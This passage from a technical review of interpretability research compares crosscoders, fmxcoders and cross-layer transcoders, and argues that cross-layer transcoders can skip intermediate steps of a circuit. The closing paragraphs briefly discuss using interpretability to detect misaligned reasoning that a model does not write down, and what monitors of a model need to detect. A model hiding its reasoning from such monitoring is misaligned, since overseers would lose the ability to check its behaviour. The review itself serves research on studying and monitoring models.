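It equals 1 if latent $i$ writes to a single layer and 8 if it writes equally to all eight. *Functional coherence* applies the same formula to the encoder's input. For each layer $l$, one replaces that layer's activations with zeros, leaves the other layers alone, and records how much the latent's activation changes:

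$$S^l_i = \text{average of } \left| \frac{f_i(x) - f_i(x \text{ without layer } l)}{f_i(x) + \epsilon} \right|, \qquad c^{\text{func}}_i = \frac{\sum_l S^l_i}{\max_l S^l_i}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The average has to leave out tokens where the latent is inactive. In the A, B, C example, B's latent is off when A is present, but zeroing layer 11 switches it on. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, that one token would contribute a ratio of 100 million if it were included.

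In the standard crosscoder for Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged above 7 and functional coherence about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that each latent depends on one or two layers, and that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features. But a latent that depends on all eight layers can also have a functional coherence of about 2. If removing one layer lowers its activation by 80% and removing any one of the other seven lowers it by 10%, its functional coherence is $(0.8 + 7 \times 0.1)/0.8 \approx 1.9$.

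They blame two properties of the standard design. Each layer has its own independent weights, and nothing in the loss discourages a latent from relying on a single layer. Their alternative, the *fmxcoder* (for "factorized masked crosscoder"), changes both. Instead of learning every weight separately, it builds them from a shared stock of patterns. In the simpler of its two versions, the encoder weight that connects position $j$ of the stream at layer $l$ to latent $i$ is

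$$E_{jil} = \sum_r W_{jr}\, U_{ir}\, V_{lr}$$

Each pattern $r$ has a direction in the stream ($W$) and a strength at each layer ($V$), and each latent has its own mixture of patterns ($U$). The main experiments use a more flexible version, called a tensor ring, with about as many parameters as the standard crosscoder.

The other change is random masking. During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being replaced with zeros, but the fmxcoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. At least one layer is missing on about a third of tokens, so a latent that reads only one layer will sometimes fail. In Pythia-410M, masking and shared weights together roughly doubled functional coherence, to about 4, but neither did so alone.

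The latents that read from the most layers seemed to be more meaningful. In an fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, latents for concepts such as verbs of advocacy and US states and cities had the highest functional coherence, around 7, while latents for digits and closing brackets had a value of 1. Demou and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini sort latents into concepts and surface patterns. It classified 128 latents as concepts in the standard crosscoder for Pythia-410M and 1,324 in the masked fmxcoder, though the number of surface-pattern latents also rose, from 3,184 to 9,074.

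They then tested how well the single best latent could classify text by properties such as language, topic or a person's occupation. The scores below are averages over six tasks of F1, which combines the share of relevant texts the latent detects with the share of its detections that are correct.

| Model | SAE | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
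| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder scored well below the SAE on three of the models. On GPT-2 Small it scored slightly higher, mostly because it got 85.0 to the SAE's 67.4 on one task, identifying the language of European Parliament proceedings.

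### Why a latent can read one layer and still span many

The two measures disagree because a latent can read a feature at fewer layers than it writes to. If a feature is present at all eight layers, the encoder needs to read only one of them to detect it, and the decoder can then write it at all eight. Such a latent would have a functional coherence of 1 and a norm coherence near 8. In a weakly causal crosscoder, every latent reads a single layer by design, so each would have a functional coherence of exactly 1, however many layers its feature spans. Low functional coherence therefore doesn't show that a feature is local.

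The digit latent, with a functional coherence of 1 and a norm coherence of 5.8, may be an example. Whether a token is a digit is fixed before the first layer, and that information may well persist through the middle of the model. If so, this is a persistent feature that the fmxcoder reads once. Similarly, masking can raise functional coherence just by training latents to read several copies of the same persistent feature.

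Functional coherence doesn't establish whether features are in cross-layer superposition either. If a crosscoder reads the neurons directly, A's latent in the A, B, C example has to read both layers, so its functional coherence is 2, the maximum for two layers. But Demou and colleagues trained on the residual stream, where a latent could read A after layer 11 without reading any other layer, even though two layers computed A.

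The probing scores don't support the idea that reading from more layers makes latents better. On Pythia-410M, shared weights without masking raised the score from 47.4 to 74.3, while functional coherence stayed at about 2. Adding masking doubled functional coherence but lowered the score to 68.1. The unmasked version also scored highest on the other three models. So the improvement over the standard crosscoder must come from something else the shared weights do. The count of concept latents can't separate the effect of shared weights from that of masking, because it compares the standard crosscoder only with the masked fmxcoder.

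Better training is a plausible explanation. A standard crosscoder can choose each weight separately, so it can represent any set of weights that an fmxcoder can. With ideal training, it should therefore reconstruct its training data at least as well. Yet on held-out text from Gemma 2 2B its squared error was 3.29, against 2.03 for the unmasked fmxcoder, so it seems not to have reached a better solution that was available to it. All variants used the same optimiser settings, and the main results come from one run each. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* mentions that training on several layers of one model was "quite sensitive". A better-tuned standard crosscoder might close some of the gap, which would also fit Lindsey and colleagues' more favourable impression of their own latents.

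The result weakens the case for using decoder norms alone to decide what a latent represents. A norm coherence above 7 means that the latents write to nearly all of eight neighbouring layers, which is unsurprising when those layers hold much of the same information. It doesn't show that the layers contributed different information.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply to Demou and colleagues or measured functional coherence in crosscoders trained by another group. Later work still mostly examines what latents write. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calculates how much of each latent's decoder norm goes to later layers in two public sets of cross-layer transcoders. In their November survey, Barez and colleagues say that crosscoders reveal which features persist unchanged and which ones later layers modify. Decoder vectors offer some evidence of that,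 but a changed direction could also mean that the latent has merged two features. Shi and colleagues more cautiously treat the gradual build-up of latents as compatible with both joint computation and amplification.

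## Cross-layer transcoders, shorter circuits and skipped steps

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, adapted the weakly causal crosscoder to predict MLP outputs instead of the residual stream, so that they could trace how a model computes its features. They trained the resulting cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Replacing the MLPs

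Each CLT latent belongs to one layer and reads the residual stream $x_l$ that enters that layer's MLP:

$$f_l = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^l_{\text{enc}}\,x_l)$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for each latent, and otherwise gives zero. The latents of layer $l$ and all earlier layers then jointly predict the output $y_l$ of that layer's MLP:

$$\hat{y}_l = \sum_{k \le l} W^{k \to l}_{\text{dec}}\, f_k$$

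Keeping only the term $k = l$ gives a per-layer transcoder, or PLT. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so its CLT needs $17 \times 18 / 2 = 153$ decoder matrices where a set of PLTs needs 17. Training minimises

$$\sum_l \lVert y_l - \hat{y}_l \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{l,i} \tanh\big(c\,\lVert d_{l,i} \rVert\, f_{l,i}\big)$$

where $d_{l,i}$ is all of a latent's decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting the active latents.

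A CLT may handle the A, B, C example better than a weakly causal crosscoder. It predicts MLP outputs from the stream that enters the MLPs, so if A is detectable before layer 10, one latent there can write A's share of both neurons' output without needing activations from layer 11.

A *replacement model* uses the CLT's predictions in place of the MLP outputs and keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues used a CLT with 10 million latents to build one for the 18-layer model, and tested it on prompts whose next token the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top next token matched the original's on half of these prompts.

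Errors build up from layer to layer, so a corrected version of the model is built for each prompt. It adds the CLT's error back in at every layer and token, and it fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. The corrected version reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly, but so would a corrected version of a very bad CLT, so the exact match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

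The corrections also make the input to each latent a simple sum. If latents $s$ and $t$ are active at the same token, and one leaves out paths through attention, $s$ contributes

$$f_s \Big(\sum_{l=l_s}^{l_t-1} d^l_s\Big) \cdot w_t$$

where $d^l_s$ is the decoder vector of $s$ at layer $l$ and $w_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of these contributions, running from the prompt's tokens through the active latents to the predicted token. It also has error nodes for whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct.

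One graph for Haiku shows how it answers "36+59=". Some latents compute the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, others compute the approximate size of the sum, and together they produce 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the final 6 in Haiku itself, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the tens digit. They warn against reading too much into the exact number, because suppressing the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would suggest.

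### Fewer steps from prompt to answer

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs and PLTs of 10 million latents on the 18-layer model by three measures. Path length is the average number of steps from the prompt to the output, with paths weighted by their influence. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from tokens and latents rather than errors, with more weight on the nodes that matter most. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error.

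| | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

These figures accompany example graphs, and averages over a larger set of prompts pointed the same way. The CLT accounts for a single step barely better than the PLTs do, but it accounts for whole paths much better, and its shorter paths may be the main reason. If about 80% of each node's input is free of error, then about $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ of the influence should be traceable over 2.3 steps. For the PLTs, with 78% over 3.7 steps, the fraction is about $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. This calculation is crude, particularly because the path lengths and the scores come from different example prompts. But it suggests that the CLT's higher replacement score is only meaningful if its shorter paths are faithful to the model, since the score rises even when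 the CLT shortens a path by leaving out something the model does.

Some shortening is useful. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph has a seven-step path in which every latent represents Copenhagen. The CLT collapses this path into latents at layer 1. Repeating a feature may help the model, since later layers tend to write larger vectors, which drown out older information unless something amplifies it. But a researcher learns little from seeing each repetition, and a single missing latent is enough to break the trace in a long chain.

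However, the PLT graph also contains a loop. The Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and then Copenhagen and Denmark latents at successive layers reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model has the same loop, the CLT lacks *mechanistic faithfulness*, meaning that it reaches the right output by different steps.

### A two-step circuit that a CLT does in one

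*Cross-Layer TopK* cites work by Georg Lange and colleagues, who have argued that CLT training rewards merging the steps of a multi-step circuit, even though a dictionary should have separate latents for the intermediate feature and the feature a later layer computes from it.

They also propose two tests to distinguish such a circuit from cross-layer superposition, in which the layers don't depend on each other's outputs. The first is whether the earlier layer writes in a direction largely orthogonal to the later layer's output, which would mean it isn't just strengthening the same feature. The second is whether the behaviour breaks when the earlier layer's output is removed from the later layer's input. The first test seems too weak on its own, because the two neurons in the A, B, C example could write in orthogonal directions and still represent A jointly. The second is also too weak on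 its own, because a layer that amplifies Copenhagen depends on the layers before it too. Passing both tests is more convincing, although a layer that only copies a feature into a new direction would also pass both.

Lange and colleagues then built a network by hand so that the correct circuit was known. It has two MLP layers and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that exactly one of the two is 1. The first layer has four neurons:

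$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad n_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one, which gives the answer:

$$o = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_1+n_2+n_3+n_4-1)$$

When $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$ and $d = 1$, $n_1 = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ and $n_4 = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, while the other two neurons are 0. The second layer computes $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so the expression is true. If $c$ were also 1, only $n_1$ would fire and the answer would be 0. The second layer relies entirely on the first, so cutting the connection between them breaks the network.

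A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it had no active latents in the second layer. Eight first-layer latents did everything. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs that make the expression true. For the input above, such a latent could be

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$$

which is 1 for that input and 0 for the other fifteen. It writes $n_1$ and $n_4$ into the first layer's output and the answer $o$ straight into the second's. The CLT has replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. PLTs trained on the same network did find the second step, although nothing in their design forced them to, since the original inputs were still in the stream for the second layer to read.

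One commenter asked for an input on which the two models disagree, arguing that unfaithfulness matters only where it leads to wrong predictions. An idealised table with four latents of this form fails on unusual inputs. With $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the network computes $n_1 = 2$ and hence $o = 1$, but none of the four latents fires, so the table gives 0. Lange and colleagues agreed that such tests would be useful, but replied that two circuits could take different steps and still give the same output on every input, as two methods of multiplication do.

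### Why the shortcut is cheap

The lookup latent above has an activation of 1 and writes three values of size 1, so its joined decoder norm is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. If it wrote only $n_1$ and $n_4$, the norm would be $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and a second-layer latent for $o$ would add another 1. Writing the answer from the first layer therefore adds about 0.32 instead of 1. The tanh favours the shortcut further, because it reduces the penalty for increases in an already active latent. Methods that only count active latents add no penalty for the extra decoder vector.

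Lange and colleagues thought the most promising fix was to add up the norms for each layer, as the original crosscoders did. In this example, both versions would then have a penalty of 2.41, so training would neither favor nor discourage the shortcut. A commenter who had tried the change on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little difference in how the active latents were spread across layers. Another suggestion was to let each latent write only to the next five layers or so. In an 80-layer model, that would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, but a latent could still skip steps within those layers.

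A lookup table is feasible here partly because there are few inputs. With ten XORs instead of two, the network would need 21 neurons, but a table would need a latent for each of the 1,024 combinations that make the expression true. Dictionary size may therefore limit this kind of shortcut in real models. The sparsity penalty would still favour the table, because when the expression is true, one latent would be active in the table, compared with eleven neurons in the network.

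### Evidence from real language models

Nobody knows the correct circuits of a real language model, so the evidence from real models is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 Small with 10,000 latents per layer. In the CLT, L0 (the number of latents active at once) was often more than three times as high at the first layer as at later ones, while in the PLTs it was similar across layers. Skipped steps would produce this pattern, but a CLT that worked as intended would also have more active latents at early layers, because it would represent an amplified feature once, where it first appears.

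*Cross-Layer TopK*, by Anyuan Zhuo and colleagues at ByteDance (November 2026), found a less lopsided pattern in Qwen3-8B. Their CLT activates exactly 360 latents per token across 36 layers, and their division among the layers is learned in training. Most went to the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, with a peak of 14.4 at layer 16. But layer 3 received 13.8, although it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the surplus at the early layers to how little it takes to write to later ones.

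The contrast was sharper in attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. Over several dozen prompts, nearly all of the direct contribution to the top prediction in the cross-layer transcoder graphs came from the first two layers, while in the per-layer transcoder graphs it grew roughly evenly with depth. But different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

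The most detailed case is the MIT software licence, which Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" it predicts "sell". The PLTs have late-layer latents that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. These latents activated on 11 of 20 new texts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made Gemma predict "selling" instead, and a similar intervention worked on an invented licence. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these latents in the CLT, whose graph led mostly back to latents for individual tokens.

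The CLT graph alone suggests that Gemma recalls the word from memory, while the PLT graph suggests that general grammar also contributes to the prediction. The interventions support the PLT account, because changing the verb-list directions affects Gemma's output. They don't show how much the memorised prediction normally depends on those directions, and Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right in this case.

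### PLTs are not a ground truth either

Ameisen and colleagues tested mechanistic faithfulness by making the same change inside the original model and its corrected replacement, then comparing the effects at later layers. One layer after the change, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical), but the differences grew quickly with depth. PLTs did about as well as CLTs on direction. The PLTs' errors were smaller one layer after the change but built up slightly faster in the largest dictionaries.

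This test is relevant to the skipping hypothesis. In the toy network, changing $n_1$ between the two layers would change the answer, but the CLT's answer would stay the same because its latents have already read the inputs. If CLTs skipped steps everywhere, we would expect them to do clearly worse than PLTs. An average over many changes could still hide skipping in particular circuits, such as the one for the licence.

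Confirming an edge by intervention is also a weaker test than it sounds. With attention fixed, suppressing a latent will almost certainly have the predicted effect on the latents it writes to directly. Ameisen and colleagues consider the effects further along the path to be the real test. The graphs do predict a good deal. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second of removing the first.

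PLTs also have problems. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured whether small changes to an MLP's input have the same effect on a transcoder's output as on the MLP's. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, six PLTs scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a selection of the MLP's own neurons. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that CLTs and PLTs behave very similarly in an image model, and that both perform poorly when replacing every layer at once. A disagreement between a CLT and a PLT is therefore a reason to investigate the model directly.

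### New training methods and open releases

Most of the newer work improves reconstruction without testing for skipped steps. On Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues' method used 20% fewer active latents than a CLT trained with JumpReLU, yet it reduced the unexplained variance in MLP outputs from 32.2% to 27.1% and raised the replacement score from 0.589 to 0.617. But the replacement score doesn't penalise skipping, and the method ranks latents partly by the combined length of their decoder vectors, so a latent that writes to more layers is more likely to be selected.

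Sparse-to-Sparse learning, also from November 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. Each layer keeps its own latents, which are trained to predict the next layer's latents, working backwards from the output. The aim is to make the links between layers easy to follow. In GPT-2 Large, the five strongest links from each latent held 54.5% of its total link strength, compared with 34.4% for a CLT and 37.4% for a crosscoder. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* acknowledges that this measure overlaps with the training objective and that the method doesn't yet provide complete causal traces. The method also loses the CLT's main convenience, because a feature that persists across layers is again represented by a chain of latents.

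Outside researchers can already run some of the missing comparisons. Besides its four-layer crosscoders, Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in December 2025, includes PLTs for every layer of the same five Gemma 3 models. According to McDougall and colleagues, it has CLTs only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Because the same team trained both kinds of transcoder, comparing them on these two models would be fairer than the earlier comparison on Gemma 2. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the CLTs as a way to decipher multi-step computations, but the toy network casts doubt on that use.

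Zhuo and colleagues have released their CLT for Qwen3-8B, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides open software for training CLTs and building attribution graphs. The compute needed for training remains an obstacle for larger models. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that one with 5 million latents for the 9B model would take about 3,800 hours.

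In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

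Skipped steps matter more for investigating why a model acted as it did than for monitoring it. A monitor may only need to detect that a feature is present, which a latent can do even if it appears too early in the circuit, but an investigation also needs the intermediate steps.
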